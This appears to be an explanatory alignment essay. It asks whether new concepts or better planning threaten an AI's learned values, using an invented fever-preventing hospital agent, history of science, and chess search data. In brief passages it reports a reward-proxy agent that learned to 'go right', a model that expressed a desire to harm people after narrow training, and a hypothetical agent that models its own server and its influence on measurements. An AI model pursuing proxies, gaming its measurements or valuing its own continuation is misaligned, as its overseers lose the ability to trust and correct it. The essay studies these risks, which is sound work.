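# New concepts or better planning: which capability jumps threaten an AI's learned values

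## World models, planning and learned values

An *agent*, meaning an AI system that chooses actions, can become more capable in two ways. It can acquire new concepts that sort the world into different categories. It can also use its existing concepts better, by comparing more courses of action, looking further ahead, or carrying out its choices faster and more reliably. Either kind of gain can come after training has shaped what the agent favours, and AI safety researchers worry that its good behaviour will then fail to keep up with its new abilities. They call the extreme case the *sharp left turn*, a predicted transition in which an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond its training while its alignment (the fit between what it pursues and what its designers wanted) does not. The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, has much the same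 definition, and its reading list begins with a post by the researcher Nate Soares.

To tell the two kinds of gain apart, one needs names for the parts of an agent.

### The textbook agent

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot's camera captures a real living room, but its controller needs only the robot's position on a floor plan to steer.

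The floor plan belongs to the robot's *world model*, which is whatever in an agent predicts how its surroundings behave and respond to its actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a world model as a pair (p, T). p links each state of the world to the observations it tends to produce, such as what the camera shows when the robot stands beside the sofa. T(z′ | z, a) is the probability that taking action a in state z leads to state z′, for example that driving forward half a metre takes the robot to a particular spot. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief, a probability for every possible state, and revises it with each new observation. The world model and the belief can both be wrong even when the agent's goal is friendly. Levine imagines a pizza-delivery drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

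An *ontology* is the set of categories and variables that a world model uses. The vacuum cleaner's might contain walls, open floor and a charging dock, but no cat. If a cat lies in the way, the robot can register an obstacle that comes and goes, but no amount of computing over the floor plan will let it treat the cat as an animal that dislikes being run into. Whether this matters depends on the task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls a representation "control sufficient" when an agent can do as well with it as with everything the agent has ever observed. A floor plan may be control sufficient for vacuuming the carpet, but not for doing so without disturbing the cat.

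The agent also needs a way to rank outcomes. A *utility function* provides one by assigning a number to each complete course of events. A *reward function* instead scores each step, and the agent aims for a high total. For the vacuum cleaner, the reward might be dust collected minus battery used.

A *planner* puts the model and the ranking to work. It runs candidate sequences of actions through the world model, scores the predicted results and picks the best. In the routine that Zhu describes, the agent simulates a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, looks at what happened and plans again, which gives errors in the model less time to pile up. An agent can also do without any of this. A *policy* is a rule that leads from what the agent has seen so far to a choice of action, and a vacuum cleaner that turns right whenever it bumps into something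 has a policy with no search in it at all. (Strictly, a planning agent has a policy too, one that it works out afresh at every step.)

An ideal agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, averaging over all the courses of events that its model predicts. No real agent can do this except in a very small world because, as Levine points out, the space of possible courses of events is exponentially large. An agent with an excellent model may still choose badly because it searches too little of that space. Better planning can therefore improve its choices without changing its model.

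An engineer can in principle replace one part of the agent without changing the others, but the utility function takes the world model's states as its inputs. A better planner leaves the score of every course of events unchanged, while a new ontology may lack the states that the old scores were assigned to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent's goal refers to categories that its new world model doesn't contain.

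### How trained networks differ

Engineers train a modern language model as a single neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers, rather than assembling it from these parts. The training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next word or word-fragment across an enormous body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, a rule assigns scores to the network's actions, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely.

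A network can learn both how the world works and how to act from a single training objective. Zhu describes writing an agent's history as one sequence of alternating observations and actions, then training the network to continue it. The network learns a policy by predicting the actions and learns what actions lead to by predicting the observations, so neither needs a separate module. Zhu cautions that a network that continues such sequences plausibly may still predict badly over long stretches, or when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way.

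Researchers therefore have to search for the world model. Li and colleagues contrast this with model-based reinforcement learning, where the designers know where the model is because they supply it or build a module to learn it. For other networks, they propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can read the state of the world off its internal activity. The network has *learned* that model only if no equally simple function could have read the same state off the raw input. They don't treat good performance as sufficient evidence, since a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table. A network can meet their definition without predicting the effects of actions, which planning requires. *General agents contain world models* (2025) starts from behaviour instead, and proves that a sufficiently capable agent's policy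 encodes a predictive model of its environment.

An agent can also learn to plan without being given a planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's training was *model-free*, with no explicit world model or search procedure provided. The researchers found plans forming in the network's internal activity, and when they altered those plans, the agent's moves changed. Its learned procedure resembled a search from both ends of the problem at once. As the plans emerged in training, the agent also began to benefit from extra computing time before it moved.

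The evidence is thinner for language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must in some sense already have planned to say "accountant". They found internal features that represented the coming word, and switching these off made the models less reliable at choosing "an". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded consistently. On rhyming couplets, which require planning further ahead, even the larger models seldom planned far. These models are fairly small and their planning is limited, but the results show that a network can improve at planning without having an identifiable planning component.

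Values are harder still to locate. A textbook agent has a utility function that someone wrote down, whereas a trained network has dispositions left by training, during which the reward shaped its weights. *Learned values* are the dispositions that make the system favour some outcomes or actions over others, and they need not match the reward. Levine describes a much-cited experiment in which researchers trained an agent to pick up a coin in a video game. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, and when it was moved, the agent's behaviour showed that it had learned to go right. Going right was a *proxy*, a stand-in that matches what the designers wanted in training but may not match it elsewhere. Both rules earned identical scores during training, so the designers could not have used the scores to work out which one the agent had learned. The difference appeared only under *distribution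 shift*, when the agent met situations unlike those it had trained on.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes such dispositions as made up of "cognitive patterns", computations that particular contexts trigger and that push towards particular actions. One example is a pattern that reaches for trash whenever the network's trash-detector fires near the centre of its view. Training gives more influence to patterns that lead to well-scored behaviour. On this account, to say that the system has a motivation is to predict its behaviour, without implying that the network contains a separate part for that motivation. The disposition in the example depends on the trash-detector, which is part of the network's ontology.

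*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) goes further and argues that an agent's way of describing the world and its way of evaluating it emerge together from experience. If that is right, the textbook separation between ontology and utility is misleading from the start. The framework is theoretical, though, and leaves open how closely the two are linked in any given network.

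Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe AI assistants at a higher level in *The Persona Selection Model*. A pretrained network can imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits strongly influence how the product behaves. They point to evidence that this later training mostly reuses concepts from pretraining. They also cite experiments in which training a model on a narrow task, writing insecure code, changed its broader disposition, and it began to express a desire to harm people. They are unsure how complete their account is.

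These dispositions may add up to something like a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that one fits language models' choices between pairs of outcomes well, and that the fit improves as models grow. Two later studies weaken the case. One of them, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 1.2 million such choices from five models while varying the task around the question, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

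Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, ran a more basic test of whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with step-by-step reasoning on, kept the right order in 58.6% of cases; the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven counts as a failure, and reasoning raised the scores at every size. Even so, the results don't support reading a single, exact utility function off these models, which have stable leanings but mostly lack precise trade-offs.

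### An invented hospital agent

This invented case keeps the parts of the agent more separate than a real network would. A hospital trains an agent by reinforcement learning to prevent fevers on a surgical ward. The agent reads the patients' charts, which record temperatures, drugs and dressing changes, and on each shift it chooses one of six orders for each patient. It loses a point for every reading above 38°C. On this ward most fevers follow some lapse in care, such as a late change of dressing, so during training fewer fevers and healthier patients go together. The agent comes to favour outcomes with few high readings, although the hospital wanted patients to get well.

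In one future, the agent keeps learning and acquires the concept of infection, a hidden condition that may or may not cause a fever. This concept lets it see that some fevers help the patient.

Some fevers help the body fight infection. According to the review *Fever in Sepsis Revisited*, studies consistently link fever-range temperatures to stronger immune responses and slower bacterial growth, and clinical data do not support treating every fever as harmful. *Fever enhances host bacterial defence while limiting mitochondrial damage* (Wu, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) identifies one mechanism, which is that a human immune peptide called LL-37 kills bacteria more effectively at higher temperatures. But extreme fever is associated with worse outcomes, and even an ordinary fever raises the body's demand for oxygen and energy, as *Antipyretic Use in Noncritically Ill Patients With Fever* notes.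 Fevers also differ in cause. In the 1895 society report *Atlanta Society of Medicine*, a Dr. J. C. Johnson divides them into "essential" fevers, where the disturbance of body heat is itself the disease, and symptomatic fevers, which are a sign of some other disease. An agent whose charts contain only "fever" cannot tell these two kinds apart.

In the other future, the agent never learns about infection. It reads the same charts in the same categories, and its predictions are no better than before, but its search improves. During training it looked four shifts ahead. With six possible orders per shift, that gave 6⁴, or 1,296, possible plans for each patient. Now it looks twelve shifts ahead, which gives about 2.2 billion plans, and its search method can find the best one without trying each in turn. Many of those plans combine treatments in ways no one on the ward has ever tried.

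Which of these futures puts the trained value at risk? Do warnings about sudden jumps in capability, especially the sharp left turn, distinguish between them?

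## What makes a gain a change of concepts

Suppose the hospital agent finds that fevers follow one drug more often than another. This improves its predictions, and the new fact fits the columns its charts already have. The charts have no column for infection, however, and two patients with identical charts may differ in whether they are infected. To represent that difference, the agent must change its ontology. A gain is a *conceptual change* if it adds, splits, merges or replaces categories in the ontology, rather than only filling in new facts under the old ones.

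The labelled columns make this easy to see, but children and scientists have none, so the people who study them have had to find other ways to tell a new concept from a new belief.

### Short worms and degrees of heat

In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (1988) describes a mother who asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He agreed, and added that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered that worms have "short worms". He could explain that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures, and that a big worm can do so little that a small one is hardly more helpless. He used "baby" to mean something other than the young of a species, so his answer was not simply a false belief about worms, as an adult might assume.

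Carey insists that having different concepts differs from holding different beliefs, but she doesn't think a single odd remark can show which is behind it. To tell, one has to look at the whole set of concepts and beliefs the remark comes from. She makes a related contrast about schooling in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*. People understand things by fitting them into the mental schemata they already have, yet science lessons are meant to replace those schemata.

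Concepts can change by *differentiation*, in which one splits into two, as when Galileo separated average velocity from velocity at an instant. They can also change by *coalescence*, in which two become one, as when later physicists dropped Aristotle's division between natural and violent motion because it marked no real difference. A simple property can also turn out to be a relation, as weight did after Newton. Some splits are shallow and leave the original concept in place. A two-year-old who can't tell collies from poodles may still use "dog" much as adults do, and learning the breeds wouldn't change that concept.

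Heat and temperature are a deeper case. Mixing a cup of water at 80°F with a cup at 100°F adds their amounts of heat but averages their temperatures, to 90°F. Wiser and Carey studied the seventeenth-century Academy of Florence, whose members were the first to investigate thermal phenomena systematically. They used one variable, "degree of heat", which sometimes referred to what we now call temperature and sometimes to what we now call amount of heat.

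Two simpler explanations could account for the same texts. The Florentines might have had only one of the two modern concepts, or they might have had both and wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise together, so that either could substitute for the other. Wiser and Carey ruled these out by examining the role of the Florentines' single quantity in their theory. The experimenters never measured heat and temperature separately, never looked for a relation between them, and gave their single quantity features of both. No theory after the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black used that quantity. A change of theory need not change the concept, though. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" kept its identity and meaning through two quite radical developments in the theory around it.

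### Planets and phlogiston

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, came to think that a scientific revolution, unlike ordinary science, requires changing part of a classification scheme. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) holds that two kinds of things can share members only if one kind contains the other. No dog is also a cat, for example. Naturalists who meet a duck-billed platypus therefore can't just add a category and have to redesign part of the scheme.

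Kuhn's example is the word "planet". Followers of Ptolemy counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth, while Copernicans counted the earth but not the sun. So "planets travel around the sun" does more than correct "planets travel around the earth", because the two sentences are about different groups of bodies. Kuhn called this sort of untranslatability *incommensurability*. The word sounds stronger than he meant it to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* stresses that incommensurable theories can still be compared. A historian can learn both taxonomies but, like a bilingual speaker, must remember which one is in use.

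The chemical revolution changed what chemists thought things were made of, as well as how they sorted them into kinds. Chemists had explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things give off. According to the philosopher Paul Thagard, quoted in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, this was the dominant theory in 1772, when Antoine Lavoisier began to form his views, but by 1789 the vast majority of chemists had adopted Lavoisier's oxygen theory. In the old theory, a metal contained phlogiston and lost it when strongly heated, leaving a powder called calx, whereas in the new theory the calx contains the metal plus oxygen.

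Modern readers can often work out what the old texts refer to. Carey notes that "dephlogisticated air" means oxygen in some passages and oxygen-enriched air in others. If we substitute the right modern phrase each time, the sentences are true but no longer fit together, because the chemist Joseph Priestley used one word for substances he thought shared an essential property. Historians disagree about how deep the break was. Klein (2014) disputes that the two systems belonged to different theoretical traditions, and points to an understanding of chemical substance that predated the 1770s by decades.

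*The Conceptual Structure of The Chemical Revolution* (Thagard, 1990) asks how one conceptual scheme can replace another. Thagard later ranked conceptual changes by how radical they are, and *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) illustrates the ranking. It starts with a new instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") and a new rule ("whales eat sardines"), followed by new parts, new kinds and new concepts. Abolishing a distinction is more radical, as is moving a whole branch of the classification, which Darwin did when he put humans among the animals. The most radical change is to the principle of classification itself, as when Darwin replaced grouping by form with grouping by descent.

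### Three grades of change

How severely a new scheme breaks with an old one depends on whether someone who knows only a thing's new category can still work out its old one. Let S be the set of situations that an agent might meet, and let φ be the function that gives each situation its category. The categories to compare are the states z in T(z′ | z, a), over which the world model makes its predictions. Call the function φ_old before the change and φ_new after it.

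The mildest change alters only the probabilities and leaves φ, the map from situations to categories, the same. The next is *refinement*, in which every new category falls wholly inside one old category. A function g then maps each new category to the old one that contains it, so φ_old(s) = g(φ_new(s)) for every situation s. In a *cross-cutting* change, at least one new category overlaps two or more old ones, so no such function exists.

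A hypothetical agent can meet six situations, a to f, and at first sorts them into two categories, X = {a,b,c} and Y = {d,e,f}.

| Change | Sorting afterwards | Old label, given the new category |
|---|---|---|
| New probabilities | {a,b,c}, {d,e,f} | X or Y, as before |
| Refinement | {a,b}, {c}, {d}, {e,f} | X, X, Y, Y |
| Cross-cutting change | {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f} | X, no single label, Y |

In the last row, g would have to return X for {c,d} because of c and Y because of d, but a function can return only one value for each input. The agent could instead pick the label that is more often right. If c occurs nine times as often as d, X is the right label for {c,d} nine times in ten, but only while those frequencies hold.

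It is safer for the agent to keep c and d apart, as in the middle row, if it can handle the extra categories. It can then recover both the old sorting and the cross-cutting one, like Kuhn's bilingual. For example, a Copernican who still tracks the sun as a distinct object can look up whether Ptolemy called it a planet. Keeping c and d apart takes four categories here instead of three. In general, combining m old categories with n new ones can take as many as m × n.

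Refinement is a demanding condition, because only 25 of the 203 ways to sort six situations into groups, including the original sorting, never put a member of X with a member of Y. Learners don't pick categories at random, so the count doesn't predict how often real learning mixes old categories. But it does show how easily refinement fails, since grouping one member of X with one member of Y is enough. Merging all six situations into one category is also cross-cutting, because the agent can't then tell which were X.

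The hospital agent could go either way with infection. If it keeps recording fever and adds infection, it has four categories (both, either one alone, and neither), and each falls inside "fever" or "no fever". That is a refinement. If it comes to sort its patients by infection alone, "infected" will include some with fever and some without, and the change is cross-cutting. Learning the concept doesn't settle the grade, which also depends on whether the agent still uses the old concept. (The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong's term *model splintering* covers failures of this kind.)

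This scheme assumes that the old concept gave every situation a definite category, which may not hold for the Florentine variable. A cup of water at 100°F has a higher temperature than a bucket of water at 80°F, but the bucket contains more heat. A Florentine asked which had the greater "degree of heat" could therefore have answered differently depending on what the experiment was about. No function of the water alone reproduces such answers. One would have to count the experimenter's purpose as part of the situation, roughly as a historian does by adding an explanatory note to a translation.

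### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own theory of when situations may share a category. It usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, a set of states and actions with a probability for each transition and a reward for each step. A *state abstraction* is a function φ from these states to a smaller set of categories. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the many existing versions under one scheme. Their companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarises the scheme. In it, one abstraction is finer than another, or refines it, if any two states that share a category in the first also share one in the second.

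Five types of abstraction differ in how much information they preserve. The finest, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains, is a *bisimulation*, which groups two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading into each group. The coarsest groups states that share a best action. Of the three in between, one preserves the values of actions under every policy, one preserves them under the best policy, and one preserves only the value of the best action.

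An agent that plans with any of the four finer types finds a policy that is also the best one in the full problem, but with the coarsest type it may not. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world in which each state consists of a colour, a counter and two coordinates. The agent must keep the colour and both coordinates to preserve the best achievable value of every action. It can drop the colour if it only has to preserve the best action and its value. It needs only one coordinate to preserve the best action alone, but if it then plans with that coordinate, it settles on an inferior policy.

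All five types depend on the reward, including bisimulation, which compares rewards directly. An ontology that is perfect for avoiding readings above 38°C may therefore group together patients whom a doctor would urgently want to tell apart, if the difference never affects a reading. McDowell (2025) interprets Kuhn's taxonomies similarly, holding that to understand a past science's vocabulary, one has to know which problems its users developed it to solve.

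*Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice between fine and coarse categories as a trade-off. Fine categories describe the environment more accurately, but an agent with little data can estimate what happens in coarse ones more reliably. Such an agent can become more capable by merging categories, so a gain in ability may well involve losing a distinction.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) applies this approach to whole histories of experience instead of single states, and treats sameness as relative to a set of skills. If so, a new skill could by itself change which histories the agent needs to tell apart.

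### Three hard cases

Suppose the hospital agent starts using one label, "drug fever", for any high temperature within a day of a new drug. The charts record both temperatures and new drugs, so the agent could already distinguish these patients from the others. The label may save computing time, but it isn't a conceptual change.

Whether a concept counts as new depends on how much combining of old concepts we allow. Any concept an agent forms from its charts is some function of the numbers in them, so if every function counts as an old combination, no concept is ever new. A concept should therefore count as an old combination only if the old model could have formed it in a step or two. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg impose a similar limit when they require that a simple function be able to read a world model off a network's activity. How simple the function must be is a matter of judgement. The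 definitions in AI-made mathematics raise the same difficulty, since a patient reader can always unpack them into older terms.

The agent's network might also develop an internal number that improves its forecasts but that no doctor can name. If the number is only a better estimate of something the model already treated as constant, such as the ward's overall rate of fever, the model's probabilities have changed but its categories haven't. If the number differs between patients whom the old model treated alike, it is a new variable, and the change is at least a refinement.

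*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives a reason to count a quantity as a concept of something even if it only helps with prediction. Quine regards physical objects as posits that make experience easier to handle. He compares them to irrational numbers, which simplify the rules of algebra even for someone who cares only about rational numbers. Infection could enter the agent's world model in the same way, as whatever quantity makes the next temperature easier to predict.

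A self-model is harder to classify. If the agent already represents its own orders and discovers that nurses carry them out late at weekends, it has learned a fact. If its world model previously left the agent out and now includes a program on a hospital server that issues the orders, it has gained a new category. This is a refinement, because the agent can now distinguish situations in which the server will be running tomorrow from otherwise identical ones in which it won't.

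Self-knowledge can also change the categories an agent uses. Suppose nurses take fewer temperatures when the agent orders more treatments. The agent used to treat all charts without high readings as one kind of outcome, whether the patient had no fever or nobody had checked. Once it understands that its orders affect how often temperatures are taken, it may start to sort charts by whether its orders affected the measuring, and each new group will contain charts with and without high readings. The count of fevers also becomes a relation between the ward and the agent, as weight became a relation after Newton.

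### Whether there is a line to draw

Quine doubted that anyone can separate a change of meaning from a change of belief. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" had meant "begat". But Quine thought it was nonsense to divide the truth of a single sentence into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact. We test sentences against the evidence together, and someone willing to make large enough adjustments elsewhere can hold on to any of them. For example, metals gain weight when they turn to calx, which is odd if they are losing phlogiston. By the usual account, the chemist Guyton de Morveau saved the theory by suggesting that phlogiston has negative weight.

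The same doubt applies to the six situations. An observer could describe the original agent as having had six categories all along and firmly believing that a, b and c behave alike and that d, e and f behave alike. Under that description, the move to {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f} changes only the agent's factual beliefs, and the grades seem to reflect only the observer's choice of description.

But two agents that fit this description may learn very differently. Under the standard rule for revising probabilities, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the agent gives no probability to c behaving differently from a, no amount of evidence will teach it the difference, and something other than ordinary updating has to change the model. If it gives the idea one chance in a thousand, enough evidence will convince it, and it is fair to say that it had the distinction from the start and seldom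 used it. This difference in what the agent can learn doesn't depend on which description the observer prefers.

Thagard also argued that formal theories of belief revision can handle only new instances and new rules, because more radical changes rearrange many links between concepts at once. Bozdag and De Benedetto responded with a formal system that covers every degree of conceptual change except the last, a change in the principle of classification. It does this by revising structures of concepts instead of sets of beliefs, so they concede a good part of Thagard's point.

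Donald Davidson's objection goes further than Quine's. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues against the idea of a scheme that organises some neutral content. He says that one can organise a closet by arranging the things in it, but that it would make no sense to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. He adds that different points of view need a common set of coordinates, which makes them comparable. He also thinks that belief and meaning are too closely connected to separate. If a friend sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", the friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently, and a listener picks whichever reading makes better sense of the friend's other beliefs. In Davidson's view, no rule or amount of evidence can settle whether such a difference is one of belief or of concept.

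Davidson mainly argues against the idea of a scheme that nobody could translate at all, and the three grades don't depend on one. He allows that one language may have a simple term that matches nothing in another, provided that both languages pick out the same objects. Here, those objects are the situations a to f. Kuhn's later examples are local in the same way, and Sankey suggests in *Taxonomic Incommensurability* that even a scientific realist has little reason to object to them.

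Davidson's argument shows that somebody has to supply the list of situations, and that the grade of a change is relative to that list. For an artificial agent, the possible histories of its sensor readings are a natural choice because they stay the same when the agent's categories change, although a new sensor would alter them. For a large language model, the histories are sequences of text, which are definite but too numerous to check one by one.

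The remaining objection is that conceptual changes lie on a continuum, and the psychologists largely agree. Carey herself assumes a continuum of conceptual differences, with incommensurable systems at its far end. In *What Changes in Conceptual Change*, diSessa and Sherin (1998) add that the possible types of change depend on what one takes a concept to be. If concepts are sets, they can split or join. But two zoologists, one classifying by form and the other by descent, might agree about every animal in a museum and disagree about the next to arrive, so comparing their current groupings would miss the difference. Real categories also have unclear boundaries. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact abstraction is of little use where no two situations are exactly alike, and they study categories whose members are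 only similar.

If the distinction is a matter of degree, it can still be measured. The *conditional entropy* of the old label given the new category is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the old label for someone who knows the new category. When all six situations are equally likely, {c,d} comes up a third of the time and leaves X and Y equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. The other categories leave none, so the average is a third of a bit. The conditional entropy is zero for any refinement and one bit if all six situations merge into one category.

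The measure depends on how often each situation occurs. If c and d each make up only 1% of cases, the average falls to 0.02 bits, and the new sorting is almost a refinement. If the agent later moves to a place where c and d are common, the figure rises even though the agent's categories have not changed. Someone who examined the agent only on its training cases could easily mistake a cross-cutting change for a harmless one.

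## What makes a gain one of planning or skill alone

In a *planning gain*, an agent finds better courses of action while its states, its transition model T and its goal stay fixed. For example, when the hospital agent looks twelve shifts ahead instead of four, its charts keep the same columns, it makes the same forecasts for the next shift, and it still loses a point for each reading above 38°C. In a *skill gain*, the same things stay fixed, but the agent carries out its chosen actions faster or with fewer mistakes.

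A gain is one of planning or skill alone only if the agent's goal stays the same. Suppose the agent's reward always covered a patient's whole stay, but the agent looked only four shifts ahead because searching further took too much computation. Looking twelve shifts ahead is then a planning gain. But if the reward covered only four shifts, an agent that aims to do well over twelve has a different goal, even though it might give exactly the same orders on the ward.

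Planning gains also have a ceiling. Of all the policies the agent could base on its charts, one prevents the most fevers, and better search can at most find that policy. A new concept can raise the ceiling. If infection helps predict tomorrow's fevers, an agent that can track infection may prevent some that no amount of search using the old categories would have prevented.

### Search and knowledge in board games

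Board games come closest to a clean separation. The rules specify the states and the transition model exactly, and the goal is to win. A chess program will never discover by searching further that bishops move differently than it assumed. Its strength is also easy to measure on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

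The computation a search needs grows quickly with depth. A chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking five *plies* (moves by one player) ahead means examining about 53 million positions, and looking six ahead means examining 1.8 billion. *Research Re* (2024) calculates that a program examining a million positions a second could manage only five or six plies at tournament speed. Programs search much deeper by abandoning a line of play once they find a better one. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) puts Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, at about 3,150 points when limited to a depth of 21, where a full tree would contain more than 10³² positions.

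Newer measurements come from programs modelled on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes one whose network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A *Monte Carlo tree search* follows the promising moves, applies the network to the positions they lead to, and uses the results to revise the estimates of the earlier moves. For example, the network might at first give a high rating to a move that wins a pawn. If the search then finds a dangerous reply, it lowers its estimate of that move and explores a safer one further.

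Braun froze the trained network and raised the number of searches it made before each move. To save time, the program also explored four lines at once at 10,000 searches and sixteen at 100,000, so its ratings at those two settings reflect both changes. The table includes a much smaller network, which Braun trained on stored positions from self-play.

| Searches per move | Rating, full network (6.3 million parameters) | Rating, small network (0.47 million) |
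|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | not tested |
| 100 | 2,456 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The full network gained 1,593 points from search with every weight unchanged. The first 100 searches brought about half of that, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. In a separate test, each doubling between 200 and 1,600 searches added about 81 points, enough for an expected score of 61% against the same program with half as many searches.

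This gives a rough value for a ply. At its most effective, abandoning inferior lines means that each extra ply multiplies the computation by about 6, the square root of 35, instead of by 35. A factor of 6 is a little over two and a half doublings, or about 200 points. The conversion is loose because Braun's program follows some lines much further than others, so it has no single depth.

A large amount of search can also make up for a weaker network. With 100,000 searches, the small network came within about 50 points of the full network with 1,000. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had earlier measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in computing during training could replace about a fifteenfold increase during play, until the program needed no search. Jones had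 expected the same improvement to take much less extra computing during play than during training, and was surprised that the amounts were so close. Jones settled on the explanation that search during play only has to solve the position on the board, whereas training has to improve the program's play in every position it might meet.

Hex also has a visible ceiling, because an older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones's best networks matched it. Below that ceiling, ratings rose smoothly with the logarithm of training compute. Neumann and Gros's *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

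A program's rating can rise because it searches more or because its network has learned more, and the rating alone isn't enough to tell which. One way to find out is to change one while holding the other fixed. Going from the small network with 10,000 searches to the full network with 100,000 gains 554 points. If the search increases first, it accounts for 176 of those points and the network for 378. If the network changes first, the search accounts for 137. That 39-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on the individual ratings, so the order hardly matters in this case, and most of the gain comes from the network.

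This comparison isolates the contribution of search, but it can't show why the larger network is better. The larger network might have concepts that the small one lacks, or it might use the same concepts to make more accurate estimates.

### How accurate a long-range planner's model must be

Outside games, an agent has to learn T, and a planner that looks further ahead relies on it more. Suppose the hospital agent's forecast for a single shift is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It will then get four shifts in a row right 81% of the time, but twelve in a row only 54% of the time. Does getting better at long plans therefore require a better model?

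*General agents contain world models* gives a precise answer for a simple class of environments. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to be in one of a chosen set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and it can also specify the action the agent takes there. Simple goals combine into sequences that the agent must complete in order, and a goal may let the agent complete any one of several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance that any policy could achieve.

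The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a drug brings a fever down by the next shift with probability P, and we want to estimate P from the agent's choices alone. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can order a dressing change and then give the drug n times in the same situation, in which case the drug must work at most k times. Or it can order a blood test and then give the drug n times in that situation, in which case the drug must work more than k times. The agent's first order commits it to one side of the bet. A competent agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, and it switches when k is close to nP. We can therefore estimate P by repeating the question for every k and finding where the agent switches. The same procedure works for every other transition.

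If P̂ is the resulting estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0) and a transition as uncertain as a coin toss (P = 0.5), the bound is about 0.22 for goals of depth n = 11, 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1001. Even an agent that often fails must be accurate if its goals are long. At depth 1001, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) has the same bound, 0.07, as a perfect agent at depth 101.

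The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction once in a thousand doses, a perfect agent at depth 101 could misestimate that probability by 0.0045, more than four times its true value. So an agent can be very good at long plans and still know little about unlikely outcomes.

*Myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve with their next step, don't need a world model. The paper constructs a myopic agent whose policy is optimal for any transition probability, so nobody could learn anything about the probability by watching the agent.

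The theorem assumes that the agent performs well on every goal in the class, which real agents don't. To see how much this matters, the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

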